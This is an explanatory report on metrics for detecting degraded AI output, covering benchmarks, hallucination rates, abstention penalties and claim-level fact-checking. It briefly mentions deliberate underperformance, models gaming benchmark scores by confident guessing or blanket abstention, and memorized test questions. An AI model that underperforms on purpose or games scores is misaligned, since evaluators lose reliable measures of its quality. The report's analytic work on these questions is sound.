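# Quality metrics for detecting degraded AI outputs: factual accuracy, logical consistency and confidence calibration

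## What degraded output means and which three properties are scored

Chatbots, coding assistants and many search tools run on language models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from large collections of text and use them to write replies. The quality of these replies can fall after a model's release, and evaluators check for this with quality metrics, which are numerical scores of the replies. Three properties suit this kind of scoring. Factual accuracy means that the answers are true. Logical consistency means that the statements within one response, or across several, can all be true together. Calibration means that the model's confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

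Ordinary software monitoring does not detect degraded output, because it tracks response times, error rates and availability. A model can do well on all of these while giving more wrong answers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and describes such faults as silent failures, which raise no software error but still harm users.

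### Degradation as a comparison

Degradation is a fall in the quality of a system's answers relative to a stated baseline on the same kind of task. The baseline may be an earlier version of the model, an earlier configuration of the same model, or the system's performance last month. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) defines degradation precisely for accuracy. Each answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and a model's accuracy is its expected score on a question drawn from a given distribution. The model has degraded if the changed version's accuracy, β, is lower than the baseline's accuracy, γ. Evaluators can only estimate β and γ from a limited number of questions, so a gap between two scores may be due to chance.

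One wrong answer, even a very foolish one, does not show that a model's output has degraded. A model with 60% accuracy gets four answers in ten wrong when it is working normally, and none of those answers shows whether last month's version would have done better. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) illustrates how little a single text reveals, using a full 16-bit model trained to recognize text from copies of itself that stored their numbers in 8 or 4 bits, a form of compression that can lower quality. When the trained model saw one text at a time, it could not identify the precision. When it saw two texts side by side, it beat chance in the 4-bit comparison but still could not distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit. The model was identifying the source of each text, not grading it, so the result is only indirect evidence about quality.

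Answers can also change without any change in quality. Computers round numbers at every step of a long calculation, and the rounding depends on the order of the steps, so (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c). As Kübler and colleagues explain, the same model can therefore write different responses on different hardware, or when the server processes a request in a different batch. This happens even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from word choice. These differences produce flips, which are test questions that one version answers correctly and the other does not. If fifty answers change from right to wrong and fifty from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. Quality has degraded only if more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

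Between March and June 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 changed its default guess about whether a number was prime, but neither version could test for primality. A widely shared comparison had appeared to show a massive drop in its ability to recognize primes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, and they also tried 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always answered that a number was prime and the June version almost always answered that it was composite, in most cases without carrying out the divisions.

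For a user who asked only about primes, however, the June version was worse. The definition therefore has to name the kind of task, because a stable or rising average can hide a decline that matters to some users. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, ran 25 programming prompts through several versions of Anthropic's Claude. Database and authentication code held steady across versions, while tasks that required a strict data format regressed more often. They also report that a database function written by one version passed every test one day and failed a test the next, which they take as a sign of an unannounced change by the provider. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and ordinary variation between runs would explain that failure equally well.

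### Where declines come from

Degradation has several ordinary causes:

- Serving faults lie in the machinery between the model and the user. Misrouted requests and faulty code for choosing words worsened some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).
- Compression makes a model cheaper to run, either by storing its parameters at lower precision (quantization) or by removing some of them (pruning). Mild compression often costs little accuracy, but when Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, dropped a quarter of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, its accuracy on factual questions fell from 26.0% to 2.3%.
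- Changed instructions or settings can lower quality while the model itself stays the same, as happened with a lower default for reasoning effort and a limit on answer length in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026).
- Further training on new material can weaken abilities that the model already had.
- Long conversations fill the model's input with its own earlier replies, and Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, measured a loss of accuracy as they accumulate.

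Underperformance can also be deliberate, which raises questions of motive that quality scores do not settle.

Whether a model counts as degraded can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to reply more warmly. On tasks such as medical advice, the warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points above those of the originals, while their scores on standard benchmarks held up. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, suspected that much of the decline came from the training data, regardless of tone. They trained models on 15,870 conversations with the original, neutral replies and, separately, on warm rewrites of those replies. Neutral training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from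 0.39 to 0.25 on a set of school mathematics problems and from 0.74 to 0.65 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The warm version scored 0.41 on the mathematics problems and 0.65 on TruthfulQA. Warmth did reduce accuracy on a test of factual recall, where the original model scored 0.66, the neutral version 0.64 and the warm version 0.60. On TruthfulQA, then, the warm version had degraded relative to the original model but not relative to the neutral version, and only the second comparison isolates the effect of warmth.

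### What a score requires

To score accuracy, an evaluator needs a reference answer, which is the answer graded as correct. The grading rule may require an exact match, look for the reference answer anywhere in the response, or compare the chosen letter with the correct one on a multiple-choice question. Reference answers are sometimes wrong, and on those questions even a model with perfect knowledge would lose marks. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, had a language model write questions and answers from Wikipedia pages, checked a sample, and found 2.8% of the reference answers wrong.

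Evaluators compute a label-free metric from the responses alone, without a reference answer. Three of the six metrics Şenol used are label-free. One of these splits a reply into steps and estimates how likely each step is to contradict the one before it. A reply that never contradicts itself gets the top score even if its conclusion is wrong.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades the output of a language model. It can decide whether a differently worded response means the same thing as a reference answer, but without a reference it can only give a subjective rating, which Naveed and colleagues class as a proxy for the judgment of users or experts. The judge is usually a hosted service that its provider may update without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that a monitoring system may therefore report a decline in the monitored model when only the judge has changed.

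Hallucination is a common name for two different errors. A response can contradict a source that the user supplied, such as a document to be summarized, or it can contradict facts about the world. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) calls the first faithfulness hallucination and the second factuality hallucination. A summary that repeats a wrong date from the document is faithful but false, and silently correcting the date would make it true but unfaithful. Bang and colleagues instead reserve the word "hallucination" for text that conflicts with the input or with the model's training data, so they count a falsehood repeated from the training data as a factual error but not a hallucination. Their definition helps trace where an error came from, but it is hard to apply to models whose training data outsiders cannot inspect.

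Hallucination rates also depend on the definition, mainly on how it treats abstentions, which are responses that give no answer, such as a refusal or "I don't know". Bang and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model attempted. On their short factual questions, this gives 45% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 48% for Llama-3.1-8B. Another convention divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including abstentions. With this convention, the same results give about 91% for GPT-4o, which abstained on 4% of the questions, and about 9% for Llama, which abstained on 83%.

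Finally, the questions come from either a test set, which is a fixed collection that usually has reference answers, or live traffic, which is whatever users send. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes test sets as snapshots whose relevance to live use is unknown and fades with time; where privacy rules are strict, evaluators may not read real queries at all. Naveed and colleagues found that correct answers for live traffic arrive late or never. Of the 78 sources in their review that presented a monitoring method or tool, only nine had evaluated it in live production.

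### One question, four answers

The three properties are easiest to tell apart when every response answers the same question, in this case which US president removed General Douglas MacArthur from command in April 1951. The reference answer is Harry Truman. Each response below has a different fault.

| Response | Fault | Accuracy | Logical consistency | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harry Truman, who was president that April. Truman had left office in January 1951." | True but self-contradictory | No penalty | Penalty | No score without a confidence |
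| "Dwight Eisenhower, who was president at the time." | False but coherent | Penalty | No penalty | No score without a confidence |
| "Perhaps Dwight Eisenhower. I am 20% sure." | False, with low confidence | Penalty | No penalty | No penalty if about one in five such answers is right |
| "Dwight Eisenhower. I am 99% sure." | False, with high confidence | Penalty | No penalty | Penalty if more than one in a hundred such answers is wrong |

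The first response gets full marks for accuracy because the grader checks only the name. One of its two sentences must be false, and a reader who relied on the second would be misled.

The entries for calibration are conditional because calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the wrong answers. They also compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one is less confident when it is wrong, its users know which answers to check, but accuracy scores do not measure this difference.

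The same table describes degradation if one response comes from the baseline and another from the changed version. If the baseline gave the third response and the new version gives the fourth, accuracy is the same, since both are wrong, but the user has lost a warning. If the baseline answered "Harry Truman, who was president at the time" and the new version gives the second response, accuracy falls and the consistency score does not change. Compression can cause this kind of loss. Wu and colleagues found that compressed models often stayed substantially confident when they wrongly answered questions they had answered correctly before compression. Repeating the question may not expose the error. If a model answers "Eisenhower" ten times out of ten, its agreement is perfect because all its answers have the same meaning.

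Measuring accuracy and calibration requires knowing the right answers, and operators of live systems rarely know them. An operator can compute logical consistency from the responses alone, on every reply as it goes out, but it does not measure truth. In the long conversations that Şenol studied, consistency fell far less than accuracy did. To catch a small decline early, an operator therefore has to rely on test questions with known answers, which may not resemble live use, or on signals from live use, which may not track accuracy. The central question in using these metrics to detect degradation is how well, and how soon, either approach works.

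## Factual accuracy of short answers

Factual questions with one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number, are the easiest to grade. An evaluator can ask the baseline and the changed version the same questions and count the right answers from each. Longer answers mix true and false statements, so evaluators have to check them claim by claim.

AA-Omniscience is a prominent test of this kind. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares AI models, published it in November 2025. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The current version, 1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

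### How an answer gets its grade

A program running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) from authoritative publications, then removed or rewrote the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the program changed it to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020.

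The model under test receives each question without documents or web search. It is instructed to give only the answer and told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. An LLM judge then compares the response with the reference answer and assigns one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8.

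| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matches the reference answer or is equivalent to it | "24.8" |
| Partly correct | Accurate, but at the wrong level of detail | "25" |
| Wrong | Contradicts the reference answer or differs from it in meaning | "28.0" |
| Abstained | Gives no answer, admits ignorance or asks for more context | "I'm not certain of the exact value" |

The wording of a response can decide its grade. The judge's instructions include a question about who first proposed a certain thought experiment in philosophy. The correct answer is Carl Ginet. If a model answers that it doesn't know but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the response counts as an abstention. If a later version of the model dropped the admission and named only Goldman, its response would be graded wrong, even if the model had lost no knowledge.

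### From grades to scores

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partly correct ones, i the wrong ones and a the abstentions. Jackson and colleagues compute three scores from these counts:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100(c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common.

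Suppose a baseline is given 1,000 questions. It answers 500 correctly and 400 incorrectly, and abstains on 100. The table compares it with four possible successors.

| Version | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 500 | 0 | 400 | 100 | 50% | 80% | 10 |
| Guesses more, without success | 500 | 0 | 450 | 50 | 50% | 90% | 5 |
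| Forgets 100 answers and abstains | 400 | 0 | 400 | 200 | 40% | 67% | 0 |
| Gives 100 answers less precisely | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 40% | 67% | 0 |
| Learns 100 answers, no longer abstains | 600 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 60% | 100% | 20 |

The version that guesses more has degraded because it gives users 50 more false answers, but its accuracy is unchanged. The hallucination rate and the index both worsen, though Bang and colleagues' version of the hallucination rate, which divides wrong answers by attempted questions, rises only from 44% to 47%.

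The hallucination rate is misleading in the other three cases. It improves when the model forgets 100 answers, because the extra abstentions enlarge the denominator. It also improves when the model becomes less precise. It reaches its worst possible value when the model learns 100 answers and makes no new mistakes. The four counts distinguish all these cases, so an evaluator looking for degradation should keep them along with the scores.

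### Scores in autumn 2026

When AA-Omniscience appeared, only three of 36 models scored above zero on its index, and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly, compared with 16% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. Haiku still had the higher index because it answered only about 22% of the questions incorrectly, compared with about 49% for GPT-5.

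Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and revised faulty ones. Models scored 2 points lower on average on the new version, so easier questions do not explain the rise.

Leading models differ far more in how often they guess than in their factual knowledge. The table combines Fable's scores with results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones using the formulas above.

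| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% | 67 | about 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 54 | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | 48 | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 46 | about 2 |

OpenAI's newest models guess about as often as Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra still had the second-highest accuracy, behind Fable 5.2.

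Whether Google's Carbon is a degraded version of Argon depends on which score the evaluator chooses. Carbon's accuracy is 10 points higher and its index 8 points higher, but its hallucination rate is almost three times Argon's, and it gives about five wrong answers per 100 questions where Argon gives two. Someone who checks every answer would prefer Carbon, while someone who acts on answers without checking might be better off with Argon, which leaves more questions unanswered but gets fewer wrong.

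Changing the effort setting can affect the hallucination rate as much as changing the model. Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so an operator comparing two versions has to use the same effort setting for both. A model can also have a low rate without much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8%.

### When a guess pays

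How a test scores abstentions determines when a model gains by guessing. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and a wrong answer loses k points, then a model with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − k(1 − q) for answering. Answering therefore scores higher on average than abstaining when q is greater than k/(1 + k).

An evaluator who wants models to answer only above a confidence of t can therefore set the penalty at k = t/(1 − t), because k/(1 + k) then equals t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess raises the expected score.

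Plain accuracy does not penalize wrong answers. If the baseline in the example above had guessed on 50 of the questions it abstained from and got five right, its accuracy would rise from 50% to 50.5%, but its index, which has a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, would fall from 10 to 6.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that Wei, Karina and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, deters guessing less strongly. Its main summary score, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of the fraction of all questions answered correctly and the fraction of attempted questions answered correctly. A guess raises the F-score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 56% therefore gains from any guess with a better than 28% chance of being right. In the example with 50 new wrong answers, the F-score falls only from 52.6% to 51.3%.

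Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models still state falsehoods with confidence largely because benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, appear too rarely for the model to learn, so it produces plausible errors. Later training could teach it to abstain instead, but developers want high benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that abstains when it doesn't know. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

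OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model is two points more accurate but makes almost three times as many errors. An index with a penalty of 1, which subtracts the percentage wrong from the percentage right, gives −51 for o4-mini and −4 for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

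Kalai and colleagues recommend changing the mainstream benchmarks, because a few additional hallucination tests would not outweigh hundreds of accuracy scores. Each question would state the threshold t, below which the model should abstain, and the matching penalty. AA-Omniscience applies a penalty, but its instructions state only that abstaining is better than being wrong, not how much better. Two models with the same knowledge could therefore get different hallucination rates if one follows the instructions more strictly.

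There are several objections to the argument:

- Incentives from scoring cannot be the whole explanation. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all face the same public benchmarks, but the hallucination rates of their leading models ranged from 4% to 59% in autumn 2026. Developers' own choices in training evidently matter a great deal.
- A penalty creates an exploit of its own. A model that abstained on every question would score zero on the index, which would have put it fourth of 36 in 2025, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. No model did this, and the lowest share of attempted questions was 42%. They suggest a penalty of half a point as a possible change, which would lower the threshold to one third. With the best models now far above zero, abstaining throughout is no longer a competitive strategy.
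- The right penalty depends on the use. A wrong dose can injure a patient, while a failed attempt at a piece of code may cost only a minute. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) makes a similar distinction and limits its case for penalties to factual knowledge. Stating a threshold in each question partly meets this objection, since evaluators can test several thresholds.
- The rule works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. A model that is 95% sure of a falsehood will answer at any of the thresholds above. Whether models' stated probabilities deserve trust is a separate question.

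The first objection limits what Kalai and colleagues can explain, but plain accuracy is still a poor measure of decline. Whatever the cause of guessing, a version that has begun to guess will score as well as its baseline, or slightly better, unless the metric penalizes wrong answers or counts them separately.

### Faulty reference answers

Some of the errors in any score come from the test itself. To estimate how many, Wei and colleagues had an additional annotator answer a random sample of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The annotator's answers matched the reference answers 94.4% of the time. About half of the mismatches came from the annotator or the grader, and the rest came from real problems with the test, such as ambiguous questions or conflicting sources. The team estimated SimpleQA's error rate at about 3%.

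A 3% error rate in a test's reference answers has little effect on a weak model's scores but distorts those of a very strong one. On such a test, a model that knew every fact and always answered would have an accuracy of 97% and an index of 94. Its hallucination rate would be 100%, because the judge would mark wrong only the true answers that contradict a false reference. As models improve, faulty questions make up a growing share of the apparent errors, and they distort the hallucination rate most.

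Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google created *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) to address the problem. They reduced the set to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and reconciling conflicting sources, and revised the grader's instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F-score at the time, 55.6%. Because the questions and grading differ, a score on the original SimpleQA is not a valid baseline for a score on the verified set.

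Scores also stop being comparable whenever an evaluator improves a test. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) reports corrections to two reference answers in a test of recall from long documents and a new version of the LLM judge, and warns against comparing the raw scores with earlier ones. On AA-Omniscience, most models scored lower after the change to version 1.1, although the models had not changed. An operator who tracked only the published number would have mistaken this for a decline in the models. Running the baseline again on the corrected test makes the comparison valid.

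A reference answer can also become outdated. A newer model that gives the current answer is then marked wrong, while an older model that gives the outdated one is marked right. SimpleQA called for questions whose answers do not change over time. Jackson and colleagues fix the answers by adding details such as software version numbers to their questions. However, fewer than 2% of the questions in their original set concern information that first became public in 2025, so a model could lose recent knowledge with little effect on its score.

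### Judges that disagree

Models differ in how well they grade. Jackson and colleagues compared four models' grades with human grades and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose grades were the closest match.

The AA-Omniscience grading instructions are not always consistent. They require a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. By this rule, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million. But another example grades "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the reference answer is 28 million, because it has too much detail. A third example breaks the rule by accepting 1.75 meters for a height of 1.73 meters. Even careful judges could therefore give the same answer different grades and each find support in the instructions.

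This matters less for comparisons between versions than for absolute scores, provided the same judge grades both versions. If the judge has to change, the evaluator can have the new judge regrade the baseline's saved responses. Any difference between the two sets of grades then comes from the change of judge.

Scores also vary when the same model answers the same questions twice. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times and found a standard deviation in the index below 0.005. This figure presumably uses a scale from −1 to 1, so 0.005 equals half a point on the published scale. The five-point fall in the example above would stand out against variation of this size, but a half-point fall would not. Significance tests are used to decide how large a difference must be to stand out.

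### Memorized questions and scores near the ceiling

If test questions leak into a model's training data, its score partly reflects memory of the test. A new model version that has seen the questions can then keep a high score even if its accuracy on other questions has fallen. To limit this, Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. It published 600 of the original 6,000 and released a new public sample with version 1.1 of the test.

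Comparing scores on public and private questions can reveal memorization, because only the public ones are likely to have leaked. Artificial Analysis reports that across 86 models in October 2026, public scores averaged 0.2 points below private ones, and the two were almost perfectly correlated. This is weak evidence against memorization, because the firm had just selected the public sample so that its scores would match the private ones. The comparison will become more informative as developers train new models after the release. If those models score higher on the public questions than on the private ones, they may have memorized public answers.

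Tests lose their value for comparing models when nearly every answer is right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) studied this problem in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 elementary prompts in groups of four closely related variants. They report that the five best models succeeded on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but the models' average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed on every variant in a group. Most of the remaining errors involved reading images, so the figures do not carry over directly to factual recall.

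This strict scoring magnifies small declines. If a model's success rate fell from 97% to 96% and its errors were independent, its chance of four successes in a row would fall from 88.5% to 84.9%. But 544 prompts make only 136 groups of four, and a score based on so few groups varies more by chance, so the larger gap isn't necessarily stronger evidence of a decline.

### Recall, search and supplied documents

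Many chatbots now search the web for facts before answering. AA-Omniscience excludes search, so its scores measure a model's recall and may be a poor guide to the answers that users of such a chatbot receive. A fault in the search tool could ruin those answers without changing the recall score. A model could also lose thousands of facts with no visible effect on the answers, because the chatbot would find them online.

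Artificial Analysis argues that recall still matters because a model has to know what to search for. A model that does not recognize "MCP" as the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, may search for an invented expansion of the abbreviation. This is a good reason to keep testing recall, but recall tests cannot replace tests of the complete system.

The FACTS Benchmark Suite, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, scores these abilities separately. In the Parametric part, models answer factual questions without tools. In the Search part, every model has the same web search tool, and the questions often require several lookups. In the Grounding part, the model receives a document and a request, and LLM judges check whether the response answers the request and whether the document supports it. In the fourth part, models answer questions about images. The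 overall score is the average of the four.

Gemini 3 Pro led at the launch with an overall score of 68.8%. It scored 83.8% with search, 76.4% on recall, 69.0% on supplied documents and 46.1% on images. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 62.1% overall, almost 7 points lower. The gain came from recall and from search, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 63.9%. On supplied documents, the score fell from about 74% to 69%. The upgrade may therefore have been a degradation for someone who used the model mainly to answer questions about contracts or reports, and neither the overall score nor a recall test would have shown this.

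## Factual accuracy of long answers

A single sentence in a long answer can be partly true and partly false. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported only some of these pieces.

Checking a response claim by claim takes five steps. Suppose a response about Marie Curie contains the sentence "She was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes, which made her a legend."

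1. Extraction: a language model lists the claims in the sentence, here the birthplace, the birth year and the two prizes. Some methods leave out "a legend" because it is an opinion.
2. Rewriting: the model replaces "she" with "Marie Curie", so that each claim makes sense alone.
3. Retrieval: a search engine or a document collection returns passages that may bear on the claim.
4. Verdict: a language model decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or leave the matter open.
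5. Aggregation: a formula turns the verdicts into a score for the response.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore established the method for biographies. It breaks a response into atomic facts, short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports. Human annotators set aside facts unrelated to the person and gave ChatGPT 58%. Checking by hand cost about $4 per response, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. The score covers only the facts a response includes, so a model can raise it by writing less. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Later parts of a response were also less accurate than earlier ones, so a new version of a model could score lower only because it writes longer biographies.

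SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search so that the method could be used on other subjects. It added a separate rewriting step, a check that removes irrelevant claims, and a score that also takes into account the number of supported claims.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE extracted trivia such as "3.2 is a number" and split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims. The paper's own method, VeriScore, extracts only claims about events or states that someone could verify. It reads each sentence together with its neighbors, so it can extract and rewrite claims in one step. It also drops SAFE's relevance check, which had discarded verifiable claims. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore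 as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with the search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42% or so. VeriScore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims in the same category, so it penalizes a true but obscure claim as much as a fabricated one.

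### Precision, recall and F1@K

Let T be the number of claims in a response, S the number of supported claims, and K the number of supported claims that the evaluator expects from a complete answer. The usual scores are:

- Precision: P = S/T
- Recall: R = min(1, S/K)
- F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or zero if S is zero

The table applies these formulas to three responses to the same request, with K = 20.

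| Response | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Very short answer | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Full answer plus ten true but irrelevant claims | 26 of 30 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Including recall keeps the short answer from ranking first, as it would have on precision alone. But the padded answer scores highest of the three, even though it contains the same four unsupported claims as the full answer and adds ten claims that don't help the reader.

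This recall only counts supported claims, without comparing the response to a list of facts it should contain. If one version makes 30 supported claims and its successor makes 20, both with perfect precision, they each get an F1@20 of 1, even if the ten missing facts were the important ones. When a response has fewer than K supported claims, leaving out a person's main achievement lowers the score exactly as much as leaving out the name of their school.

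The choice of K has a large effect on scores. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on SAFE's test with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims across the models being compared, so adding a model that makes many claims can lower the other models' scores. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) consider K too arbitrary and report the number of supported claims instead.

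### Better splitting and checking

The way a method divides the text also affects the score. Suppose a response contains ten claims, eight of them supported. If the extractor breaks one supported claim into four overlapping fragments, the count becomes 11 of 13, and precision rises from 80% to 85% with no change in the response. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) proposes three tests of a good split: the claims should cover the whole text, add nothing to it and not repeat one another. An extractor that replaces a wrong birth date with the right one fails the second test, and the response then gets credit for a fact it got wrong.

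Splitting an answer into small claims loses context, but large claims hide errors that affect only part of them. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore keeps this as one claim, so a wrong year would make the whole claim unsupported. TriQua stores the population as the core fact and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers, so a wrong year would make only one of the three units unsupported. On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by about 8 percentage points on average, and VeriScore's by about 9. Random errors of this size largely average out over many biographies, but a consistent bias would remain.

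Splitting claims can also make the results worse. On short, complex claims that came with their evidence, Liu and colleagues got the best results by checking each claim whole. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to long responses. It maps the entities in a sentence and the stated facts that connect them. If the map is compact and in one piece, the system checks the sentence whole. Otherwise it checks each connection, and if the evidence is inconclusive, it writes a narrower claim and searches again.

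Wang and colleagues compared the systems on 2,468 sentences using balanced accuracy, the average of a system's accuracy on each kind of sentence. ElementCheck scored 57% at distinguishing supported, refuted and undecidable sentences, and VeriScore scored 52%. When the researchers merged the refuted and undecidable categories, both systems scored about 74%. In a simplified version of ElementCheck, raising the number of search results from ten to twenty did not improve the verdicts, but adding the second, narrower search did, increasing the share of unsupported sentences it caught from 16% to 52%.

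*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to do every step of the fact-checking. The model groups claims about the same subject, searches only when its confidence about a group is low, and reuses what it finds. It needed about 3 searches per response, compared with about 107 for SAFE and about 16 for *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster variant of VeriScore. On a set of long responses with human labels, EAVer still accepted 36% of the unsupported claims, while VeriScore accepted 50% and SAFE 66%.

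Errors of this kind make a decline look smaller than it is. If a checker accepts a fraction a of the claims it should accept and a fraction b of those it should reject, the measured precision is aP + b(1 − P), where P is the true precision. A true decline of d points therefore appears as a decline of (a − b)d. With b at 0.36 and a at, say, 0.90, a 4-point decline in precision would appear as about 2 points.

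### Testing the scores themselves

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the gains in factual accuracy reported by the developers of five training methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results in the original setups. They then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, and used VeriScore to grade its answers to about 490 requests for biographies and 250 other factual requests.

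No method substantially improved on the original model. One small gain was statistically significant, a 0.017 increase in FactGRPO's F1@K on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 37% compared with the original model's 35%, but only because its average answer had shrunk from 274 words to 3, and its F1@K was about 0.04.

Changes to the scoring procedure mattered far more than the training method. Within each row of the table, the responses are the same.

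| Change in procedure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Discount supported claims that are irrelevant to the request | For models that answer at length, precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on other requests |
| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results | For models that answer at length, precision falls by about 20 points |
| Raise K from 5 to 29 for biographies | The original model's F1@K falls from 0.44 to 0.33 |
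| Exclude responses without claims instead of scoring them zero | FAITH's precision on other requests rises from 10% to 78% |
| Run the same scoring again | Fewer than half of the responses yield an identical list of claims |

The ranking of the methods also changed with the evidence. FLAME and FactGRPO had slightly lower precision than the original model with web search, but higher precision with Wikipedia. The Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, so most of the difference reflects what the articles leave out.

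Even the choice of K can affect whether a result is significant. When the team added one more FactGRPO run to the pool, the median number of claims in the biographies rose from 20 to 23. With K set to the new medians, every F1@K score fell by 0.01 to 0.02, and FactGRPO's gain was no longer significant.

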